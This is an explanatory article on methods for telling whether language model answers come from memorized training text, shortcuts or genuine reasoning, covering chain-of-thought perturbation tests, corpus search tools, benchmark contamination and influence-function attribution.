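A model that can recall a fact may still base its answer on something else. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists. The models sometimes chose the wrong one even though they answered separate questions about each scientist correctly. Fame did not explain these errors, which were no more common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The models seem to have relied on associations between a person and, for example, an institution or award, instead of the detail that should have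 decided the question.

### Questions that combine two facts

Some questions require a model to find one fact and use it to find another, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can work out that the year was 1984 and that the Games were in the United States. It can also say "United States" because Johansson's name and that country often appear together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed this cue by excluding questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

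Invented facts give even more control. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that combined two facts and required an immediate answer. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was real. A model that succeeds with one invented fact must have combined the two, because the answer to the whole question appears nowhere in its training text.

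Some models are much more likely than others to have combined the facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, published in January 2026, tested models on facts they had already learned, with questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Without writing any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of the two-step questions and 34 percent of the three-step questions. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31 and 7 percent. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reported much weaker results for eight-billion-parameter models pretrained on a trillion tokens. The prompt stated three birth years and three links between people, and guessing would have scored 33.3 percent. The best models scored about 50 percent, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

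So when a small model answers such a question correctly without written steps, it may well have used a shortcut or made a lucky guess. It is more plausible that a stronger model did the intermediate step internally.

### Changing the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can change this reasoning while keeping the question the same. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early tests on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If the answer changes, the model was using the altered text; otherwise, it could reach the answer without that text.

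*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a stricter account of what it means for an answer to depend on written reasoning, in which the prompt should affect the answer only through that reasoning. The reasoning is necessary if changing it changes the answer, sufficient if it determines the answer, and complete if it contains everything relevant that the model took from the prompt. If a misleading hint in the prompt changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning is incomplete, even if it reads well.

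Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often a model's answer follows a changed written step. They took questions that a model had answered correctly with at least three written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. An alteration could be a wrong number or a sentence confidently asserting a wrong answer. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer.

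| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Knowledge questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed the altered step more often on the harder tests. The figures for hard reasoning are probably too high, because the automatic scoring sometimes counted right answers as wrong. In a random sample of Gemma's answers to those questions, human annotators found that 24 percent had followed the error, compared with 44 percent according to the automatic labels. The order of the three tests stayed the same. DeepSeek's model, trained specifically to reason, resisted errors better and seems to have corrected them more often.

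On school mathematics, Gemma usually continued as if nobody had changed the step. It could have worked out the answer again from the question, which was still in the prompt, or had the answer before it wrote anything. Jia and Mu's test shows whether the written steps constrain the answer, but they point out that it cannot show what the network was computing.

Reasoning steps near the end tend to affect the answer less. In the Gemma experiments, the share of wrong answers was 33.5 percent after early changes to the reasoning and 22.5 percent after late ones. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which steps stopped having an effect after 70 to 85 percent of the text. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that, after a certain point, further steps had little influence on the final answer. A model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer, according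 to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026).

Tests of this kind can also make copying look like reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models complete solutions to school mathematics problems and introduced errors into the last third. For a Qwen model with three billion parameters, this lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points when the solution ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points without that line, so the model had mostly been copying the stated answer. When Garcia left all the steps correct and changed only the stated answer, models with three to seven billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63 to 100 percent of cases. A model with 14 billion parameters did so in 30 percent of cases, and one with 32 billion in about 1 percent.

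Jia and Mu deleted the original last line, but some of their altered steps stated a wrong answer, which the small models they tested may have copied. Copying is a less likely explanation when the altered numbers are in the middle of a calculation. When Jia and Mu changed such numbers in hard arithmetic problems, Gemma reached a wrong answer in 64.5 percent of cases, so on those problems it was calculating with what it had written.

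Garcia recommends first asking the model the question without any reasoning steps. If it does just as well without them, errors in the steps will not change its answers either, so unchanged answers don't show which steps matter. Testers should also check where in the text the answer appears, and change steps at every position.

### What a variant cannot show

Every altered question or chain of thought is a new prompt, and the model's output shows what the model does with that prompt. Testing a set of variants therefore measures how the model would behave under various conditions, whereas the original answer came from a single run under one condition. The results are evidence about the mechanism that produced the original answer only if the same mechanism produced the answers to the variants. The mechanisms may differ, since the model could recall the answer to the original question but compute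 the answer to a variant.

The addition network of Du and colleagues gave a memorized wrong answer, 7143, for 3012 + 2473, but added similar pairs of numbers correctly. Someone who tested it only on the similar pairs might have inferred that it had also added 3012 and 2473. Its answer to 3012 + 2473 reveals the memorization only because that answer is wrong.

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions about documents, runs into the same difficulty. The researchers wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions and made versions in which invented names, dates and numbers replaced the real ones. When the replacement changed the answer to a question that required reasoning, all nine models tested did worse on the invented version. They gave the real answer in only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of these errors, less often than one might expect if they had been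 recalling the real answers.

This result is evidence against recall on the invented versions but gives little evidence about the originals. A model that recalls an answer about the Apollo program would not be expected to give it for a space program with a different name, dates and astronauts. Tighidet and colleagues do not identify which mechanism caused the drop.

A model that solves the original question but none of its variants probably lacks a general method, but this evidence is not conclusive. Unfamiliar names can disrupt a method the model does have, and small changes in the instructions can affect whether it uses information it has learned. When Wang and Song added a sentence promising a bonus for specific labels, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied remembered occupations for 29.3 percent of public figures, up from 17.0 percent. It supplied none when they added a reminder that the person might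 only share a name with someone famous. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never supplied a remembered occupation under the standard instructions, although they recognized 93 and 99 percent of the figures.

These tests are most useful for ruling out candidate mechanisms. If the model gives the right town for Astrid Lindgren but doesn't give that town for any other Astrid or Lindgren, neither half of the name is enough to produce the answer. If the answer changes with every rewording, it probably doesn't come from a firmly stored fact. When two mechanisms would each have produced the right answer, testing more variants may only confirm that both are available.

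*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for written reasoning. Altering steps can show whether reasoning generally affects a model's answers, but it does not directly determine whether a particular chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer. Examining the model's internals does not automatically resolve individual cases either. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied models given a document they may already have seen in training. Such a model can read from the document or recall it, and the resulting text can be identical. The researchers compared the model's activations with and without the document, and could often tell whether the document came from before or after a cutoff used to separate training text from new text. They stress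 that this does not establish which source the model used for any individual output.

It is safest to draw conclusions about the original question from a variant when no difference between the two affects how the model produces its answer. The most obvious difference that could matter is that the training text contained the original question and its answer but not the variant.

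## Searching the training text for the answer

If a developer has published a model's training text, anyone can check whether it contained a question and its answer. Few developers have done this, but the training text is public for the Pythia models and for the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. The developers of Llama and Qwen have published their models' weights but not the training text, and the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini have published neither.

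### Finding and counting phrases

Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so search tools sort the text in advance. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted by the text that starts there. This puts all copies of "Lindgren was born in" next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last copy by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens, and their places in the list give the number of copies. Counting a phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a smaller index to search larger collections of web pages for test questions.

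Counts of short word sequences, called n-grams, show what a model could predict from the wording alone. For the shortcut that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London", the relevant figure is

$$P(\text{London} \mid \text{was born in}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{was born in London})}{\text{count}(\text{was born in})}$$

If London has the highest share of any place, the model could have learned the shortcut. A search can also count the documents that contain two phrases anywhere, such as "Astrid Lindgren" and "Vimmerby". This catches wordings of the fact that nobody thought to search for, but it also counts documents about the theme park in Vimmerby that never say where Lindgren was born.

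Searching for the sources of a long answer is harder because most of its short phrases occur in many documents. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo models. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it searches all 3.2 billion training documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. It first finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training text. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and contain unusual words. Finally, it fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how closely their topic matches the conversation. The slowest steps, finding the stretches and fetching the documents, take about 4.5 seconds for an average response.

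### Comparing a model's probabilities with corpus counts

A model rarely copies a whole chain of reasoning, but it may choose a single number because that number often follows the preceding words. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, developed a method called STIM (Source-aware Token-level Identification of Memorization) to detect this. For each token $x$ in the reasoning, STIM takes the 20 tokens that the model considered most likely at that point and compares their probabilities with how often they occur in similar contexts in the corpus:

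$$\text{STIM}_s(x) = \rho\Big(\{P(x_i \mid p)\}_{i=1}^{20},\ \{f_s(x_i)\}_{i=1}^{20}\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the question and everything the model has written so far, and $f_s(x_i)$ is a count for candidate $x_i$. The function $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. STIM calculates three scores, which differ only in what $f_s$ counts.

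| Score | What $f_s$ counts |
|---|---|
| Local | How often the candidate directly follows the preceding words, using the longest run of them that occurs in the corpus together with $x$ |
| Mid-range | How often the candidate occurs together with five influential tokens from the model's own answer |
| Long-range | How often the candidate occurs together with five influential tokens from the question |

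The researchers find the influential tokens by altering the context and measuring how the prediction changes. For the mid-range score, they use only the shortest prefix of the answer that still leads the model to produce $x$. The highest of the three scores indicates the dominant source.

In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga" appears in a list. The list as printed in the paper has nine entries, six of them "pitanga". The model wrote that the word was "appearing 5 times" and gave a tenth position. For the token "5", the local score was 0.81, the mid-range score 0.24 and the long-range score 0.03. Li and colleagues conclude that the model was following a common phrase, "appearing 5", instead of counting.

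The size of these scores is easier to judge from the formula for Spearman's correlation. With 20 candidates and no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{20\,(20^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a candidate's places in the two rankings. At 0.81, the typical difference is between three and four places. At 0.03 it is about eight, as it would be for two unrelated rankings. The model's preferences therefore closely followed what usually comes after "appearing" and had almost nothing to do with what usually occurs near the words of the question.

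#### Correct and wrong steps

Li and colleagues applied STIM to the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on four tasks: school mathematics problems, the bare formulas from those problems, counting fruits in a list, and capitalizing book titles. They also made unusual versions of each task, for example with larger numbers, binary numbers, rarer fruits, or an instruction to capitalize only the last word. On the mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 82.0 percent to 25.6 percent on the unusual versions.

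For each task and version, the researchers sampled 200 correct and 200 wrong answers and examined one step from each. In a wrong answer, this was the first step that a separate checking model scored as probably faulty. In a correct answer, it was the weakest step, meaning the one with the lowest score.

Correct steps had higher memorization scores than wrong ones on the ordinary versions, but lower scores on the unusual versions. Li and colleagues conclude that memorized patterns help a model with familiar problems and mislead it on unfamiliar ones. They found the same reversal when they tested a smaller OLMo 2 model, with seven billion parameters, on mathematics problems and capitalization.

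| Version of the task | Mean score, correct steps | Mean score, wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.392 | 0.356 |
| Unusual | 0.443 | 0.468 |

These differences are too small to classify a single answer. Oddly, scores were also higher on the unusual versions, where the model had less to memorize. Li and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on patterns that do not fit. The model might also have given its candidates similar probabilities, so that little besides frequency determined their order.

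STIM was better at finding errors. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was a wrong token 31.2 percent of the time, compared with 14.2 percent by chance. The local score was the highest of the three for 44 to 67 percent of the wrong tokens, depending on the task and version.

#### Why a high score does not establish a cause

A model that works out the right answer can also get a high STIM score. Suppose the right number is only the tenth most common after "appearing", but the model counts correctly, gives that number the highest probability, and ranks the other 19 candidates by frequency. The right number moves up nine places and nine others each move down one, so $\sum d_i^2 = 81 + 9 = 90$ and the score is 0.93. That is higher than for the "5" in the pitanga example, even though counting determined the answer. STIM measures how well frequency explains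 the order of all 20 candidates, but we usually want to know why one of them came first.

Frequency in the training text can also correlate with other causes of a correct answer. Sums of small numbers are common there but also easy to calculate, so a model may do better on them for either reason.

The counts are approximate because Li and colleagues took them from a corpus called Dolma 1.7, but Liu and colleagues list a different corpus, olmo-mix-1124, as OLMo 2's pretraining text.

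### Asking a model to complete a test problem

When the training text is not public, researchers can give a model the beginning of a test problem and see whether it completes the problem word for word. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with mathematics tests. One problem in the MATH-500 test begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n^{th}$ power?" and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different problem.

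The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60 percent.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests appeared after the Qwen2.5 models, so we would expect the zeros there if the model had seen the older tests in training. Llama's results show that the endings can rarely be guessed. Given the same 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6 percent of the problems correctly, and Llama answered 2.4 percent correctly.

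Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* and found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama-3.1-8B or a 7B OLMo 2 model.

Larger commercial models have memorized test problems too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 tried different prompts to get other models to reproduce memorized text from a test of fixing errors in public software. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini did this when given only a task's identification number.

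These tests provide better evidence of memorization than finding a text in a corpus, because they show that the model can reproduce the text. But they don't show how the model got the answer. Qwen may have recited the rest of the question about $2^{24}$ and then calculated the answer. It can do this by working out that $n$ has to divide 24 and that seven whole numbers greater than 1 do.

Recall is easier to establish when an answer contains a detail that nobody could work out from the question. One SWE-bench task requires a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the software had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. That information must have come from outside the task description, most likely from the release notes.

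### Copies the model may not have used

A model does not store everything in its training text. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) tested GPT-Neo-125M on about 16 million Wikipedia passages from its training text. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next 50 exactly for only 4,047 passages, about one in 4,000. GPT-Neo-125M is very small, and larger models memorize more. A model is more likely to store a passage that is repeated in training, but repetition does not guarantee it. For the Pythia models, Eichin and colleagues had examples of passages that occurred more than five times in training but could not be extracted, and of passages that occurred five times or fewer but could.

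Even a passage that a model has stored may play no part in its answer. When OLMo correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, OLMoTrace found that the line calculating the number of ways to choose four things from ten, 210, also appeared in the training text. A model that knew the formula would write much the same line without having memorized it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents their tool finds as causes of the output. Research that estimates the influence of individual documents has also found that documents containing the answer often had little influence.

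A dispute about Qwen shows how hard it is to tell whether a copy of the answer in the training text caused the model's correct answer. Reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards some answers, improved Qwen's MATH-500 results even when the rewards were random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the training making it easier for Qwen to retrieve what it had memorized. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

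Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, disagreed. They found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 27.2 to 53.6 percent on a set of logic tasks called Operation, although the model could not complete any of those tasks from a partial prompt. They argue that random rewards work when a model is already good at a type of task, whether or not it has seen the test. Their result shows that such an improvement does not require memorization, but memorization may still have caused the improvement on MATH-500.

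Yan and colleagues found that changing the strength of certain MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised or lowered its results on tests they considered contaminated. This is more direct evidence that the model used memorized material. However, they treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training with faulty rewards and right afterward, which could also happen for other reasons. MinervaMath was one of their two main contaminated tests, but when Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave the model 60 percent of each problem in that test, it completed only 0.4 percent of them exactly.

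### Copies that a search misses

An exact search for an English sentence about Lindgren's birthplace will not find the same fact in Swedish, or in English with the words in a different order. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of a piece of code first after someone had renamed its variables. Each new name interrupts the match, and the short matches that remain occur in many programs. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that an ordinary web search, with a language model judging the results, was better than infini-gram at detecting whether test questions were online.

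*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that allows for different wording and searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds for most queries. It represents each word as a vector and accepts replacements with similar vectors, so a search for "olympics gold medalist" also finds "olympics silver medalist". To keep the number of combinations manageable, it builds each phrase from the beginning and drops it as soon as the words so far do not occur in the corpus.

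Yoneda and colleagues searched the training text for 2,564 test questions. Exact matching flagged 338, and the new tool flagged another 36, of which 29 were real near copies. The tool compares individual words, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States" and would still miss many paraphrases.

Eleven of the 29 were copies with different numbers. One test question gives the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11, and asks for the larger number. The corpus contained the same question with 139 and 19, followed by its solution. The test answer is 18 and the corpus answer is 79, so the model could not have copied its answer from that solution, but it could have learned the method or a template for filling in the numbers.

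Searching by meaning finds far more matches. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched one percent of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all the data from its later training. They looked for "semantic duplicates", which are differently worded items where learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They selected candidates using vectors that represent the meaning of whole passages, then had a language model judge them. Every problem in MBPP, a test of simple Python programming, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76 percent of the problems in a test from the contest site Codeforces. None of the standard filters that developers use to remove test questions from training data caught more than 6.5 percent of these duplicates.

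Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, so it had not merely memorized individual answers. But it did not improve on a test of detective stories that was meant to require similar reasoning. The researchers call this shallow generalization, though the model scored close to chance on the detective stories, so a small gain might not have shown.

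A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model worked out its answer. Better evidence comes from questions whose answers could not have been in the training text, as when a model proves a conjecture that nobody had proved before. After Qwen2.5 was released, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. There are so many possible expressions that the model is very unlikely to have seen a particular long one and memorized its answer. It could still have recalled intermediate results. One expression begins with $45^2$, and a model may well remember that this is 2025 while it calculates the rest.

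## Estimating which training documents the answer depended on

A search of the training text can find a page that says Astrid Lindgren was born in Vimmerby, but it can't show whether the model would have answered differently without that page. The direct test is to delete the page, retrain the model from scratch, and ask the same question. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining, and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes it as the conceptual gold standard for measuring how training examples shape a model.

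Nobody can measure the effect of every document behind a large language model by retraining without it, because each document would need its own training run. Two runs on the same text also produce different models if they start from different random weights, and that difference can hide the effect of a single document. Researchers therefore estimate the effect from the model they already have. They usually use the influence function, a tool from statistics that estimates how an output would change if one document counted for slightly more or less in training.

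### How an influence function works

Training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L(x,\theta)$ is low if the model predicts the tokens of document $x$ well. An influence function starts by giving one document a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(x,\theta)\right]$$

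Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the original model. With $\epsilon = -1/N$, the extra term cancels the document's share of the average, which has the same effect as deleting the document.

At the minimum, a small step in any direction leaves the total loss nearly unchanged, so its gradient is zero. If $J$ is the average loss, then

$$\nabla J(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(x,\theta^\star(\epsilon)) = 0$$

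Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(x,\theta^\star) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x,\theta^\star)$$

The Hessian $H$ is a table of the average loss's second derivatives, which measure its curvature in every direction. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the document would move the parameters, and the inverse Hessian adjusts how far. The parameters move little in directions of high curvature, where many other documents constrain them, and further in directions of low curvature.

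The last step goes from the parameters to the answer. Let $f$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "Vimmerby". By the chain rule, the influence of document $x$ on the answer is

$$I_f(x) = -\nabla f(\theta^\star)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x,\theta^\star)$$

A positive score means that more weight on the document would make the answer more likely. Deleting the document should change $f$ by about $-I_f(x)/N$.

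We can check the estimate's accuracy on an invented model with one parameter, trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6. The loss for each number is half its squared distance from the parameter, so the parameter ends up at the mean, 3, and the Hessian is 1. For the number 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3, so deleting it should move the parameter by −3/4, to 2.25. The parameter would actually move to 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3. The estimated change is in the right direction but too small, because the method extends the effect of a very small change in weight to a complete deletion. With a million numbers, the difference would hardly matter.

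Language models don't meet the conditions of this derivation. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss has many low points instead of one. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that influence functions can predict retraining results poorly in these conditions. They better predict how the model would change if a document's weight were removed while a penalty kept the model's predictions close to the original ones. The score for the Vimmerby page therefore measures how sensitive this trained model is to that page, and only roughly predicts what a new model trained without the page would answer.

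The Hessian is also too large to compute. For a model with seven billion parameters, it would have 49 quintillion entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately and assumes that the activations entering a layer are independent of the error signals coming back to it. Two much smaller matrices can then replace the layer's part of the Hessian. TRAK treats the network as if it were linear near its final parameters, and it compresses the gradients with random projections so that the matrix built from them is small enough to invert. The methods that need the least computation leave out the Hessian and measure how well the gradient of the document matches the gradient of the answer.

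### Recall and procedure in two Cohere models

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used EK-FAC to test whether models reason by retrieving answers from their training data. The study covered two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. If a model retrieves an answer, a few documents containing that answer should have a large influence. If it applies a general procedure, many documents should each have a small influence, and the same documents should influence its answers to many questions of one type.

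The researchers asked each model 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line through two points for both. The models could solve at least 80 percent of such problems. The researchers chose the factual questions so that each model answered half of them correctly.

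Ranking all the pretraining documents for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining. Ruis and colleagues therefore sampled five million documents of 512 tokens each, taking some from every batch of the training run. For each question, they estimated how much each document had influenced the whole response, including the written steps. They divided these scores by the amount of information in the response so that they could compare long and short responses.

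| What the researchers looked for | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 2 questions | None |
| Slope questions with a slope calculation in the 100 most influential documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The 500 most influential documents are the top 0.01 percent of the sample. For a question about the world's tallest mountain, documents with the answer ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh. Ruis and colleagues think the answer appeared less often for the larger model because its factual questions were more obscure, such as one about the year a library at Yale opened. These percentages also include questions the model answered incorrectly, so they do not show how often a correct answer depended on a document that stated it.

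For the reasoning questions, the researchers also counted an answer as present if separate documents together contained all the steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. Most of the influential documents contained neither the answer nor these steps. The influential documents for the slope questions included a multiple-choice problem about the slope formula and a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line from two points.

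A document's influence on one slope question also predicted its influence on other slope questions with different numbers. The same was true in three of the four combinations of model and task, but rarely for factual questions. To test whether similar wording explained this, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that state the slope of a line and then ask for it, so that no calculation is necessary. Influence mostly did not correlate across these questions. Some of the correlation on the real questions seemed to come from the formatting of the steps, but most seemed to come from the procedure.

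Two documents illustrate the difference. A list of trivia questions that includes the height of Everest was among the ten most influential documents for 4 of the 40 factual questions. A worksheet on the order of arithmetic operations was among the top ten for 11 of the 20 sums. The worksheet contains 5 − 3 = 2, a step in one of those sums, but that can't explain its influence on the others.

Per unit of information in the response, each document also had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones. The influence of the top documents varied less between reasoning questions than between factual ones. We would expect this if the model had learned the procedure from many interchangeable sources.

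#### Other explanations

To check whether the answers to the reasoning questions were missing from the sample, Ruis and colleagues searched part of it. Outside the top 500, they found documents with answers to steps of 13 of the 20 sums. For the smaller model, 9 of the 43 documents they found with the answer to a step ranked in the top 0.02 percent, compared with 35 of 73 documents with factual answers. The larger model gives weaker evidence, with 4 of 7 documents for steps and 15 of 17 for facts ranking that high.

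The sample might also have missed the rare documents the models relied on. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant and because models would hardly need rare documents to subtract small numbers.

A harder objection is that simple differences such as 7 − 4 = 3 are extremely common in training text. If thousands of documents contain the same fact, each one may have little influence, even if the model recalls the fact instead of calculating it. The height of Everest is also common, yet documents stating it ranked near the top, so frequency alone doesn't necessarily keep a document from ranking highly. Still, the study gives stronger evidence that the model uses a general procedure for the order of the steps than for each subtraction or multiplication within them. A model could have learned how to find a slope from the JavaScript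 function and still recall that 74 − 73 is 1.

The calculation also left out the parameters of the attention heads, where some reasoning takes place, and the text used in later fine-tuning. Ruis and colleagues say their evidence supports a procedural strategy but does not prove it, and they do not rule out that models sometimes retrieve reasoning from contaminated training data.

### A test with invented facts

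To test whether a method ranks the right documents first, researchers need facts whose sources they know. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) created such facts for a test called CATT (Controlled Attribution Benchmark). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about invented functions, each of which returns the same value for every input. The function names were new tokens, so the model could only have learned the values from these documents. The test questions used a format that did not appear in the documents.

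Yu and colleagues could then change one property of the data at a time. With 50 functions and one document for each, TRAK found the right document about 90 percent of the time. With 50 differently worded documents for each function, fewer than 10 percent of TRAK's top 50 were right, compared with 2 percent for a random ranking. EK-FAC's score fell from 70 to 45 percent. When the researchers added documents that matched the format of the test questions but were about irrelevant functions, TRAK's score dropped to almost zero.

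BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, did well throughout. It ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The function names were unique, which made keyword matching easy, and Yu and colleagues say that future tests should remove this advantage. Still, most methods that use the model's gradients failed to find the sources, even though they were recognizable from their text.

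#### Why the scores missed the sources

A document's score is an average over its tokens, and only a few of those tokens state the fact. The rest add noise, an effect Yu and colleagues call dilution. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the usual loss is $-\log p$. Yu and colleagues compared it with the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

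$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

If the model assigns a token a probability of 0.99, the factor $1-p$ reduces that token's contribution to a hundredth. At a probability of 0.5, the factor halves it. The tokens that state a well-learned fact can therefore contribute almost nothing, while an unpredictable word elsewhere in the document contributes a lot. Repeating the fact in 50 documents probably raises the probability the model assigns to those tokens in all of them, which would explain part of the drop.

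Yu and colleagues used the log-odds loss and averaged the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one of the hardest settings, the simplest gradient method had found 1 percent of the sources, no better than chance. Averaging only the top tokens raised this to 30 percent, changing only the loss raised it to 35 percent, and making both changes raised it to 100 percent. The gradients therefore contained the information needed to find the sources, but the standard calculation had obscured it.

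The researchers also checked the new loss on an existing test of real facts. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much its factual accuracy fell. Removing the largest number of documents lowered accuracy by 8 percent with TRAK's original scores and by 40 percent with the new loss. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30 to 46 percent. Averaging only the top tokens made little difference here, so the best way to combine tokens seems to depend on the documents.

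All the CATT answers were single tokens, and the models learned the facts in a short round of fine-tuning, so the test does not show how well the corrected scores work for a long solution or for facts learned in pretraining. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC with the usual loss, so dilution may have affected their rankings too.

### When many documents give the same fact

Repeated facts are a problem even for a method that perfectly measures the effect of removing a document. Suppose two pages give Lindgren's birthplace. In this invented example, a model gives "Vimmerby" a probability of 0.90 if it was trained on both pages, 0.88 if it was trained on only one, and 0.10 if it was trained on neither. Someone who tested the pages one at a time would see the probability fall by only 0.02 and conclude that the answer depended on neither page, although removing both lowers the probability by 0.80.

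Adding pages leads to the opposite error. A model that has seen neither page gains 0.78 from either one, so the two gains add up to 1.56, about twice what the pages achieve together. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* points out that adding up the members' scores, the standard way to score a group, double-counts near duplicates in this way. The paper adds a term for how the effects of two documents overlap. Across six combinations of dataset and model, the resulting scores predicted the effects of retraining without whole groups much better than earlier influence methods.

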